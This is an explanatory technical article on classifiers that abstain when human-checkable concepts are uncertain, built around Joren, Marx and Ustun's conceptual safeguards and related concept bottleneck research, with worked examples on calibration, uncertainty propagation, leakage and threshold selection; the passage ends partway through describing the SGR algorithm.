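# Classifiers that abstain when human-understandable concepts are uncertain

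## Abstention and concept bottlenecks: the background

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "melanoma" or "not melanoma" to a photograph of a skin lesion. Some classifiers first estimate the probability that each of several concepts is present, and then predict the label from those estimates alone. Concepts are named properties that a person can check in the input, such as an irregular pattern of blood vessels. If the estimates are too uncertain to support a label, the classifier can abstain, which means it outputs no label. A person can then resolve the abstention by checking a few of the concepts. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) calls this arrangement a conceptual safeguard.

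The paper illustrates this with a single skin lesion. The system's concept estimator gives Dotted a probability of 70%, irregular blood vessels 30% and Pigmented 10%. From these and some further concepts, the system computes a 62% probability of melanoma. It may only output a label at 90% or more, so it abstains. A human expert then looks at the image and, without having to give a diagnosis, settles two of the concepts, setting Dotted to 100% and irregular vessels to 0%. The probability of melanoma rises to 95%, and the system outputs "melanoma". (The caption describes the expert as confirming the presence of both concepts, although the second is absent. In this literature, confirming a concept means establishing its true value.)

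The example joins two older lines of research, one on classifiers that may abstain and one on classifiers that predict through concepts.

### Selective classification

An ordinary classifier labels every input, including those on which it does little better than guess. A selective classifier may abstain instead. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe it as a pair of functions: one predicts a label, and the other decides whether to accept or reject that prediction. Writing y for the true label, ŷ for the output and ⊥ for an abstention, two quantities describe how well the pair works:

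- Coverage = Pr(ŷ ≠ ⊥), the share of inputs that receive a label.
- Selective accuracy = Pr(ŷ = y | ŷ ≠ ⊥), the accuracy on those inputs.

Much of the literature uses selective risk instead of selective accuracy. When every mistake counts the same, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 lesions and gets 800 right, for a full-coverage accuracy of 80%. If it instead abstains on the 400 lesions where it is least certain, and gets 570 of the other 600 right, coverage falls to 60% and selective accuracy rises to 95%. The abstentions remove 170 of the 200 mistakes, but they also send a person 230 lesions that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Coverage and selective accuracy are overall averages, so they can hide large differences between groups of people.

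Each confidence threshold gives a pair of values for coverage and selective accuracy, and plotting these pairs gives the accuracy-coverage curve, or the risk-coverage curve if risk replaces accuracy. A designer has to choose a point on the curve. Joren and colleagues aim to maximise coverage subject to selective accuracy of at least α, a target the designer sets in advance. One can also fix the coverage and minimise the risk, as *SelectiveNet* (2019) points out. The names for these problems vary. Joren and colleagues call theirs the "bounded abstention" model and cite *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), which uses the term "bounded-improvement" for maximising coverage under a limit on risk.

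*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of abstention, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where the classes overlap or the model has the wrong form to separate them, and more training data may not help. Novelty rejection concerns inputs that differ too much from the training data, for example because a sensor is broken. A conceptual safeguard deals with ambiguity. It relies only on the model's probabilities, which may be confident even for a badly distorted photograph.

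### From Chow to deep networks

The idea of abstaining began with machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the recognition of worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned a weight to each possible consequence of a decision and minimised the expected loss. As an alternative, he minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is one of the two problems above. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that this paper and his 1970 paper both concern the case where the underlying probability distributions are fully known, which they almost never are in practice.

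El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for what earlier work had called classification with a reject option, and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve from a finite sample. They assumed a user who sets an error limit, say 2%, and wants the classifier with the largest coverage within it. They began with a limit of zero, assuming that some classifier in the candidate set is perfect. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits the training data and abstains only where these disagree, so it achieves zero error without having to reject every input. If the candidate set is finite, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Infinite sets can lack any such guarantee. Even for linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on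 which any learner that ensures zero error has to abstain everywhere. Requiring very low error can therefore eliminate nearly all coverage, and no abstention rule avoids this in general.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the method to deep networks. They object to schemes that require a price for each error and each abstention, because in many applications nobody can say what the prices are (their example is an autopilot that disengages). Their user names a tolerable error rate instead. The method takes a network that is already trained, ranks inputs by the network's largest output score, and searches for a threshold on that score at which a statistical bound, computed from labelled examples, keeps the error below the target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their network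 was wrong on about 6.5% of validation images without abstention. With abstention, and a guarantee meant to hold with probability 99.9%, they measured the following on images they had held back:

| Target error | Measured error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Reducing the error to about a seventh therefore reduced coverage by roughly a fifth. On the much harder ImageNet collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv report a guaranteed error of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. The error also depended heavily on the choice of confidence score. When only the single best guess counted, using the largest output score gave an error of 10% at 60% coverage, while using the variation between repeated randomised runs of the network gave more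 than 20% at the same coverage.

### Calibration

Geifman and El-Yaniv only need a score that ranks inputs well, because their method finds the threshold by counting mistakes on labelled examples. A designer who wants to read the accuracy directly off the threshold also needs the probabilities to be calibrated. A predicted probability p for a binary label y is calibrated if Pr(y = 1 | p = t) = t for every value t.

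If a model gives each of 100 lesions an 80% probability of melanoma, it is calibrated at that level when 80 of them are melanomas. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and a rule that accepts any prediction with at least 80% confidence will be right on 60% of these lesions. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. It gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the probabilities are correct, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it loses this optimality when the probability estimates contain errors.

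A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 30% of lesions in a clinic are melanomas, a model that gives every lesion a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it will abstain on every lesion if it must be 90% confident to make a prediction. A selective classifier needs probabilities that are calibrated and often close to 0 or 1. Joren and colleagues assume that both the part of their system that estimates concepts and the part that predicts the label are calibrated. They suggest adjusting each part after training with a standard technique such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve from a model's raw scores to probabilities.

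### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the second line of research its present form. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept detector g estimates the concepts from the input x, and a front-end model f predicts the label from those estimates. The prediction f(g(x)) therefore depends on the input only through the concept estimates. In the paper's main example, the input is a knee X-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output is a grade of osteoarthritis severity. In another, the model identifies a bird as one of 200 species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

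Models that predict concepts and then use them to predict a label existed by 2009, for recognising faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted the label directly from the image soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that almost any such network can become a concept bottleneck model if the training data include concept labels. The method is to resize a layer so that it has one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept.

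*Concept Bottleneck Models* compared three ways to train the concept detector and the front-end model. Independent training fits the detector on inputs with their true concepts, and the front-end model on true concepts with their labels. Sequential training fits the detector in the same way but then trains the front-end model on the detector's estimates, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises the label error plus a weight λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the model distort the concepts when that helps it predict the label.

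| Training | Front-end model learns from | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | estimated concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | estimated concepts, adjusted during training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept training | not applicable | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate on the knee X-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, but it lowered accuracy on the bird images by two to seven percentage points.

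In return, the user gets test-time intervention, in which a person replaces an estimated concept with its true value and the front-end model computes the label again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by taking the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They intervene on the concept inside the model and make no claim about causes in the body. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling, for example, may improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause osteoarthritis.

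How well intervention works depends on how the model was trained. With no concepts corrected, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two, but with all ten knee concepts corrected it did better, because its front-end model learned from true concepts, which are what the person supplies. A front-end model that learned from estimates may have learned to compensate for the detector's habitual mistakes, in which case a correction can make its prediction worse, as Joren and colleagues warn. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a joint model with a very small λ, where inserting the true concepts slightly raised the error.

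Conceptual safeguards therefore use independent training. As *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) states, the front-end model then sees true concept values during training but probabilities when in use. For example, it learns from lesions that either have irregular vessels or lack them, but later it may receive a 30% probability that a lesion has them. Joren and colleagues handle this mismatch by averaging the front-end model's output over all possible concept values, weighted by their probabilities.

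### A narrower question for the person

Each of the two lines of research has a weakness that the other can address. When an ordinary selective classifier abstains, an expert has to decide the whole case and the model's work on it is lost. If the classifier abstains on 40% of cases, the expert still has 40% of the original workload. A concept bottleneck model offers a smaller task, since a person can correct one concept and leave the rest alone. But its basic design doesn't indicate which predictions need attention. To catch every wrong concept, a radiologist would have to check every X-ray, so little of the work would be automated.

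When a concept bottleneck model can abstain, people don't need to review the cases where it is confident, and for the others the system can show a person one or two specific concepts to check. That may take less time and expertise than making the full decision. Joren and colleagues give the example of a bird photograph, where someone with no training can confirm that a wing is red, but identifying the bird as a red-faced cormorant may take an expert. How much this saves depends on the task. If the only people who can recognise irregular vessels in a lesion are dermatologists who could diagnose it at a glance, asking them about the vessels instead of the diagnosis saves little.

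This approach also requires more than ordinary selective classification does. The training data need concept labels as well as final labels, and few datasets have them. Those that do are often incomplete, which is one reason Joren and colleagues suggest training a separate detector for each concept on whatever examples are labeled for it. Concept labels can partly offset this burden by reducing the number of training examples needed. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. But the labels can also be unreliable. The bird attributes were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. The concepts must also capture most of the information in the input that helps predict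 the final label. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that a selective classifier without concepts may do better when they don't.

People must also be able to verify the concepts. Joren and colleagues restrict their method to concepts that the person checking them can detect correctly, because a confirmation replaces the estimated probability with 0 or 1. In the melanoma example, a dermatologist who is only fairly sure that the irregular vessels are absent still sets their probability to 0%, and the resulting 95% is higher than the evidence warrants. This requirement can be hard to meet. Even in the knee data, the concept values that Koh and colleagues treated as the truth came mostly from a single radiologist, with no consensus reading to check them.

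## From concept probabilities to a label probability

In the skin-lesion example, the system turned concept probabilities into a 62% probability of melanoma by taking a weighted average of the front-end model's outputs. Joren and colleagues call this uncertainty propagation and derive it from two assumptions about the data.

### The formula and its two assumptions

Let x be the input, y the label (0 or 1) and c a list of m concept values, such as (0, 0, 1). The aim is to find p(y = 1 | x), the probability of a positive label given the input. One can always split this probability according to the values that the concepts might have:

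p(y = 1 | x) = Σ p(y = 1 | c, x) · p(c | x)

The sum runs over all 2ᵐ possible lists c. This is the law of total probability, and it holds without any assumptions. But the system can't compute either factor, because the front-end model never sees x and the concept detector gives a separate probability for each concept, not for combinations of them. Joren and colleagues make one assumption for each factor:

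- Assumption 1: given the concepts, the label is independent of the input. Once all the concepts are known, the photograph has no further information about the diagnosis. The first factor becomes p(y = 1 | c), which is the front-end model's output f(c).
- Assumption 2: given the input, the concepts are independent of one another. The second factor becomes the product of the separate concept probabilities.

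Together they give the propagation formula:

p(y = 1 | x) = Σ f(c) · Π p(cₖ | x)

If the detector gives concept k a probability of 0.7, its factor in the product is 0.7 wherever cₖ = 1 and 0.3 wherever cₖ = 0. When a person confirms a concept, its probability becomes 0 or 1, so half of the terms are zero and the formula still applies.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) had already prescribed this averaging in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, for what they call hard concept bottleneck models, whose front-end model accepts only 0s and 1s. Joren and colleagues use the average to decide when to abstain and which concepts a person should check.

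### A worked example

For their synthetic datasets, Joren and colleagues generate three concepts and make the label positive with probability

f(c) = logistic(c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ − 2), where logistic(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose a front-end model has learned this function exactly, and the detector gives the three concepts probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. There are eight combinations:

| c₁, c₂, c₃ | Probability of the combination | f(c) | Product |
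|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.021 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.081 | 0.500 | 0.041 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.009 | 0.731 | 0.007 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.441 | 0.731 | 0.322 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.049 | 0.881 | 0.043 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.189 | 0.953 | 0.180 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.021 | 0.982 | 0.021 |

The last column adds up to about 0.64. Two simpler methods give higher numbers. Rounding each concept probability to 0 or 1 gives (0, 0, 1) and a label probability of about 0.73. Inserting the concept probabilities directly into f gives logistic(0.8), or about 0.69.

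Rounding treats (0, 0, 1) as certain although its probability is only 44%. It also ignores how close a concept's probability is to 0.5. If the third concept's probability fell from 0.7 to 0.51, rounding would still give 0.73, but at 0.49 it would give 0.12. Propagation would give 0.54 at 0.51 and 0.52 at 0.49.

Inserting the probabilities uses all of them, but it applies the logistic function to the average score instead of averaging the function's outputs. The function flattens out at high scores, so raising the score from 1 to 3 adds 0.22 to the output, while lowering it from 1 to −1 subtracts 0.46. Unfavourable combinations therefore lower the average by more than favourable ones raise it. The two methods would agree if f changed linearly with each concept.

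Havasi and colleagues compared inserting the probabilities with averaging over concept values on real data. They predicted an early-warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", using front-end models of the same design trained on true concepts. Inserting the probabilities gave the right score 45.9% of the time, and averaging 46.6%. On bird photographs the difference was much larger (72.8% against 79.5%), but there the averaging model also had a more flexible front-end and trained for longer, so the whole difference can't be attributed to averaging.

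Discarding concept uncertainty also lowers accuracy when a language model replaces the front-end model. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave language models a written list of an image's properties, with or without how certain each one was. On skin lesions, including the certainties raised macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all classes equally, by 0.25 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the model. On photographs of everyday scenes, the gains reached 26 points. Scores on the scenes were 14 to 20 points higher when the certainties were matched to the right properties than when they were mismatched.

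### The cost of averaging

Three concepts require eight evaluations of the front-end model. The 17 skin-lesion concepts require 131,072, which is still quick when the front-end model is a logistic regression. Joren and colleagues describe the computation as negligible for most front-end models, but the 112 concepts in their bird data would require 2¹¹² evaluations, or about 5 × 10³³.

For such cases they suggest a Monte Carlo estimate. The system draws a 0 or a 1 for each concept according to its probability, runs the front-end model on the resulting list, repeats this M times and averages the outputs. The standard error of the estimate is at most 0.5/√M, however many concepts there are. Havasi and colleagues used 200 draws, so their standard error was at most 0.035. In the three-concept example it would be about 0.02, which could move a prediction across an abstention threshold if the true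 value is close to that threshold. With 10,000 draws the standard error is at most 0.005.

### When concepts depend on one another

Assumption 2 allows concepts to be correlated across a dataset, but not once the input is known. In the synthetic data, each concept depends on three of five binary inputs, and all three concepts share two of these, so the concepts are correlated overall. But Joren and colleagues add random errors to each concept separately, so the concepts are independent for a given input, and both assumptions hold by construction. Good results on these data therefore can't show how well the method works when the assumptions fail.

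A made-up case shows what can go wrong. A dark patch in a photograph is pigment with probability 80% and a shadow with probability 20%. The lesion has both irregular streaks and irregular pigmentation if the patch is pigment, and neither if it is a shadow. The front-end model correctly gives a 98% probability of melanoma when at least one of the two concepts is present and 2% when both are absent. The detector correctly gives each concept a probability of 80%.

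| Concepts present | Product formula | True probability | f(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Exactly one | 0.32 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Probability of melanoma | 0.94 | 0.79 | |

Both parts of the system are correct, but the product formula gives 94% when the true probability is 79%, because it treats the two concepts as separate evidence even though both rest on the same dark patch. A system that requires 90% confidence to give a label would output "melanoma" here and be wrong in about one in five such cases.

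Correlation can also make the formula underconfident. If the front-end model gave 98% only when both concepts were present, the product formula would give 63% instead of the true 79%. One can't tell whether the formula is overconfident or underconfident without knowing how the concepts depend on one another and how the front-end model uses them.

Real concept datasets violate Assumption 2 in predictable ways. Joren and colleagues turn seven categorical annotations of skin lesions into 17 yes-or-no concepts, and different values of one category usually exclude each other. If a detector gives each of two such values a 50% probability, the product formula gives a 25% probability to both being present and 25% to neither, so half of the probability goes to combinations that can't occur. The problem is more extreme in the bird data, where every photograph of a species has the same concept labels,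 so the 200 species have at most 200 different lists of concept values. When a detector can't distinguish two species, its predictions for all the concepts on which they differ are right or wrong together. The product formula spreads probability over mixtures that belong to no species and were not in the front-end model's training data.

Havasi and colleagues measured how much this matters by predicting the concepts one at a time, each from the input and the concepts already sampled. This autoregressive method follows the chain rule of probability and doesn't need Assumption 2. It got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the bird photographs, against 68.0% for a model that predicted each concept independently. Label accuracy rose less, from 79.5% to 81.7%, and on the hospital data it rose from 46.6% to 48.5%. Neither experiment measured how often confident labels were wrong, the most important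 error rate for a classifier that abstains.

### Missing concepts

Assumption 1 fails when the input contains information about the label that the concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so if they are equally common, the front-end model gives each a probability of 50%, even for a clear photograph, and the classifier abstains. Confirming the concepts doesn't help, because the detector was already certain of them.

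When the detector is certain and correct about every concept, f(c) is the actual share of positives among inputs with those concepts, so missing concepts reduce coverage without creating false confidence. False confidence becomes possible when concepts are uncertain. Suppose blurred photographs come mostly from a specialist clinic with many melanoma cases. The blur makes the concepts uncertain and is also evidence about the diagnosis, but the propagation formula accounts only for the uncertainty.

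To detect missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The score compares the information about the label in the concepts alone with the information in the concepts and the input together, and it equals 1 exactly when Assumption 1 holds. If concepts are missing, a side-channel can carry additional, unnamed concepts that the model learns. In tests by Havasi and colleagues with incomplete concept sets, this recovered the accuracy that the hard model had lost. But they acknowledge that people may be unable to interpret the learned concepts, in which case nobody can confirm them.

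### Leakage and independent training

A concept bottleneck model can also compensate for missing concepts without a side-channel, by encoding extra information about the label in the concept probabilities, which is called leakage. In the cat and dog example, a detector trained together with its front-end model can learn to give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, while still correctly predicting that both concepts are present. The front-end model can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities, even though both animals have fur and a tail.

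Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by giving models of the knee X-rays only one concept at a time. For comparison, they predicted the severity grade from the true value of that concept alone, which gave a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Independently trained models had similar errors, between 0.58 and 0.79, but jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A single concept can't supply that much information about the grade, so the joint models must have put other information into the concept's estimated value.

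On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues found that a jointly trained model identified the species correctly 82.1% of the time but got the full set of concepts right only 0.1% of the time. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces leakage to failures of Assumption 1. The bird result suggests a wider cause, since Havasi and colleagues consider that concept set complete. A model can also benefit from using the probabilities to pass on correlations between concepts.

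Leakage would harm a conceptual safeguard in two ways. Uncertainty propagation uses the concept probabilities as weights, and a probability that also encodes the species or the diagnosis is the wrong weight. Confirmation replaces that probability with 0 or 1, which erases the hidden information, so a person's correct answer can make the label prediction worse. Independent training prevents the front-end model from learning to use hidden information, because the model is trained only on true concept values. The detector's training objective doesn't include the label, so it doesn't reward hiding label information in the concept probabilities. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three standard methods that makes concept bottleneck models work as intended.

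Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, and found that even the independent model's "wing pattern" concept responded to the whole bird. They caution that saliency maps may be poorly suited to these models. If the maps are accurate, the detector infers the wing pattern partly from the rest of the bird, and its mistakes on different concepts will tend to occur together, contrary to Assumption 2.

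Other researchers have tried to remove leakage while keeping graded concept values. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, report that the natural remedies don't fully work. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, to obtain concept probabilities without leaked information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses how the network represents each concept. Ordinary training requires the concept to be predictable from its representation, but the representation may contain other information too. The paper's "minimal" models must also predict the representation from the concept.

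### Probabilistic concept bottleneck models

A single probability can't distinguish a clearly visible wing of ambiguous colour from a wing outside the picture. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) represents each concept as a normal distribution in a space with two learned anchors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model samples points from the distribution, computes a probability for each point from its distances to the two anchors, and averages the probabilities. The volume of the distribution is a separate measure of uncertainty. A linear transformation maps the distributions of all the concepts into a class space, where the volume of the resulting distribution measures uncertainty about the label.

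Kim and colleagues covered the centre of test photographs and checked whether the measured uncertainty rose. It rose for a larger share of photographs in their model than in an ordinary concept bottleneck model or one with Monte Carlo dropout. Predictions were also less accurate for photographs with higher uncertainty, which an abstention rule relies on. Accuracy on the birds was similar, at 68.0% compared with 67.0% for the ordinary model. Using only the centre of each cloud gave 67.9%, so sampling made little difference to accuracy. Sampling could still matter for abstention, because two methods can agree on the most likely class but give it very different probabilities.

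These models don't solve the problem in the dark-patch example, because each concept has its own cloud and nothing links one cloud to another. Kim and colleagues also list leakage as a limitation, since their class predictor learns from the concept representations and not just from 0s and 1s.

### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) replaces Assumption 2 with a model of how the concepts vary together. For each input, a network predicts the mean and covariance of a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, the raw scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. To predict a label, the model draws a set of logits, converts them to probabilities, draws a 0 or a 1 for each concept and runs the front-end model on these values. It repeats this many times and averages the front-end model's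 outputs. This is the Monte Carlo estimate described above, except that the draws for different concepts are correlated. Because the front-end model receives only 0s and 1s, hidden information can't reach it through graded values.

The covariance also allows one confirmation to change the probabilities of other concepts. Suppose two concepts each have a logit with mean 0 and variance 1, so each has a probability of 50%, and the covariance between the logits is 0.8. When a person confirms the first concept, the method moves its logit to 2.58, the upper limit of a 99% confidence region. The mean of the second logit then shifts by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, and its variance falls to 0.36. This raises the second concept's probability to about 87%, whereas the product formula would leave it at 50%.

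In the dark-patch example, if a dermatologist finds that the streaks are absent, the patch must be a shadow and the true probability of melanoma falls to 2%. The product formula still gives 79% because it leaves the other concept at 80%. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that when concepts are correlated, a model that ignores their dependence may need several corrections, while one that includes it could need fewer.

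Vandenhirtz and colleagues also measured how well calibrated the concept probabilities were. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points:

| Model | Birds | CIFAR-10 | Their synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts | 2.44 | 4.93 | 22.38 |
| Autoregressive | 2.73 | 6.07 | 13.54 |
| Stochastic | 1.85 | 2.22 | 15.57 |

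The stochastic model was better calibrated than the independent one on all three datasets, and it made predictions about 15 times faster than the autoregressive model. Its accuracy was similar to that of the other methods before any corrections, and it improved more than they did with only a few. The calibration figures assess each concept separately, though, and each concept's probability is perfectly calibrated even in the dark-patch example. A safeguard would also need evidence that the label probabilities are calibrated. Vandenhirtz and colleagues don't test abstention.

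The normal distribution captures only linear dependence between logits, and the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of concepts. It also treats a person's correction as the truth, so a mistaken confirmation would affect several concepts instead of one.

Later models represent uncertainty and dependence in other ways. *EQ-CBM* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) encodes concepts probabilistically with energy-based models, which assign a score to each possible configuration instead of a probability. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an energy-based approach that scores inputs, concepts and labels together, and causal approaches that model directed links between concepts. Its own method addresses both dependence and missing concepts by adding residual variables for information that the concepts lack and modelling them jointly with the concepts. Correcting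 a concept therefore also updates the residual. Otherwise, a residual could still support a label after a person has corrected the concept behind it.

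## When the classifier abstains, and what accuracy that guarantees

Once a conceptual safeguard has computed a label probability, a simple rule turns it into a prediction or an abstention. Joren and colleagues call this rule the selection gate. It has one setting, a threshold τ between 0 and 0.5. Writing ȳ for the label probability, the gate

- predicts 0 if ȳ < τ,
- predicts 1 if ȳ > 1 − τ,
- abstains if τ ≤ ȳ ≤ 1 − τ.

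In the melanoma example, τ is 0.1, so the gate abstains at 62% and predicts melanoma at 95%.

For a given τ, how the system computes ȳ can determine whether it abstains. In the three-concept example, rounding the concept probabilities gave 0.73, inserting them directly gave 0.69 and propagation gave 0.64. At τ = 0.3, the gate predicts 1 only when ȳ is above 0.70, so it predicts 1 with rounding and abstains with the other two methods. If both propagation assumptions hold, 0.64 is the correct probability, and the prediction made with rounding would be right for only 64% of inputs with these concept probabilities.

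A higher τ gives more coverage and requires less confidence. At τ = 0 the gate abstains on everything, and at τ = 0.5 it abstains only when ȳ is exactly 0.5. The caption of the accuracy-coverage diagram in Joren and colleagues' paper reverses this, with full coverage at τ = 0 and none at 0.5. Their measured coverage rises with τ, as the formula implies, so the caption is probably a mistake.

### The accuracy guarantee

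Joren and colleagues justify the gate with a standard result (their Proposition 1) that selective accuracy is at least 1 − τ if ȳ is calibrated.

To prove it, split the accepted inputs into those that the gate labels 1 and those that it labels 0. Let w be the share that it labels 1. Then

selective accuracy = w · Pr(y = 1 | ȳ > 1 − τ) + (1 − w) · Pr(y = 0 | ȳ < τ).

Every input labelled 1 has ȳ above 1 − τ, so by calibration more than 1 − τ of these inputs are positive. Every input labelled 0 has ȳ below τ, so more than 1 − τ of these are negative. Selective accuracy is a weighted average of two numbers above 1 − τ, so it is above 1 − τ too. (If the gate abstains on every input, selective accuracy is undefined and the result is empty.)

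The same argument shows that selective accuracy equals the average confidence of the accepted predictions, which can be well above the minimum. If the gate accepts 300 lesions with 92% confidence and 300 with 98% at τ = 0.1, its selective accuracy is 95%. A designer who sets τ to 0.05 to reach 95% accuracy would keep only the 300 lesions at 98%, half as many as the gate could accept and still meet the target. Setting τ to one minus the target accuracy is safe but can cause needless abstentions. If the probabilities are calibrated, the designer can instead raise τ until the average confidence of the accepted cases falls to the target.

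The proof treats the two predicted labels separately, so the guarantee holds for each. At τ = 0.1, at least 90% of "melanoma" predictions are right, and so are at least 90% of "not melanoma" predictions. The guarantee doesn't hold for each true label. Suppose the gate accepts 1,000 lesions in a screening programme. The classifier labels 980 "not melanoma", each with a 5% probability of melanoma, and 20 "melanoma", each with a 95% probability. Selective accuracy is 95%, but the 980 include 49 melanomas and the 20 include 19, so the classifier misses 49 of the 68 melanomas among the accepted lesions. A designer could reduce these misses by using a stricter threshold for ruling melanoma out than for predicting it. Geifman and El-Yaniv list separate control of false positives and false negatives as future work for their own method.

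The guarantee also doesn't extend to individual cases or to groups of people. Suppose a model gives 1,000 lesions a 91% probability of melanoma. One group of patients has 800 of these lesions, of which 768 (96%) are melanomas. A second group has the other 200, of which 142 (71%) are melanomas. In total 910 are melanomas, so the model is calibrated at 91% and the gate accepts every lesion at τ = 0.1. But 29% of the diagnoses in the second group are wrong. Only calibration within each group would rule this out.

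### Calibrating the propagated probability

Joren and colleagues connect the guarantee to a calibrated front-end model, but the gate receives the propagated probability. As the dark-patch example showed, correlated concepts can make that probability too high even when both components are correct.

The propagated probability ȳ can also be wrong when both propagation assumptions hold. Suppose half of all lesions have both irregular streaks and irregular pigmentation, the other half have neither, and the photograph always shows which. The concepts are then certain given the photograph, and therefore independent given it. A weak detector that can't tell the two kinds of lesion apart gives each concept a probability of 50% on every photograph. It is calibrated, since each concept is present in half of the lesions. Suppose also that the front-end model correctly gives a 98% probability of melanoma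 if at least one concept is present and 2% otherwise. The product formula gives a 75% chance that at least one concept is present, so ȳ is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.74 for every lesion. At τ = 0.3 the gate predicts melanoma every time and is right half of the time, although Proposition 1 seems to guarantee 70%.

The formula uses the true probability of each concept given the whole photograph. Calibration is a weaker property, because it requires only that a detector's stated probabilities match frequencies on average.

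One remedy is to calibrate ȳ itself on labelled cases that played no part in training. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, a and b:

calibrated probability = logistic(a · s + b)

Here s is the raw score, which can be the log-odds of the propagated probability, ln(ȳ / (1 − ȳ)). In the weak-detector example, the fitted curve would turn 0.74 into 0.50, and the gate would correctly abstain on every lesion, because the detector's output contains no information.

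Platt scaling corrects ȳ only on average. Suppose ȳ is 94% for two groups of lesions, and this is too high for the first group because of a dark patch but correct for the second because the concepts are clearly visible. The fitted curve gives both groups the same new probability, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. The curve also has a fixed S shape that only two numbers adjust, so it can't correct every pattern of error.

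When a person confirms a concept, the system computes a new ȳ, and a calibration curve fitted to unconfirmed cases may not calibrate it well. A designer can check this by simulating confirmations on the held-out cases, using their stored concept labels, and measuring calibration again.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

If the probabilities aren't well calibrated, Joren and colleagues suggest treating the output as a mere confidence score and choosing τ with the algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv, called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The designer names a target error rate and a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail, and supplies m labelled cases. For a conceptual safeguard, the confidence score is the larger of ȳ and 1 − ȳ. The algorithm then works as follows:

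1. Sort the m cases by confidence.
2. Place a threshold in the middle of the range still under consideration. Count the n cases at or above it and the k mistakes among them.
3. Compute an upper limit b on the true error rate of the cases that this threshold accepts.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat for ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds in all.

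The upper limit b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉, with j running from 0 to k.

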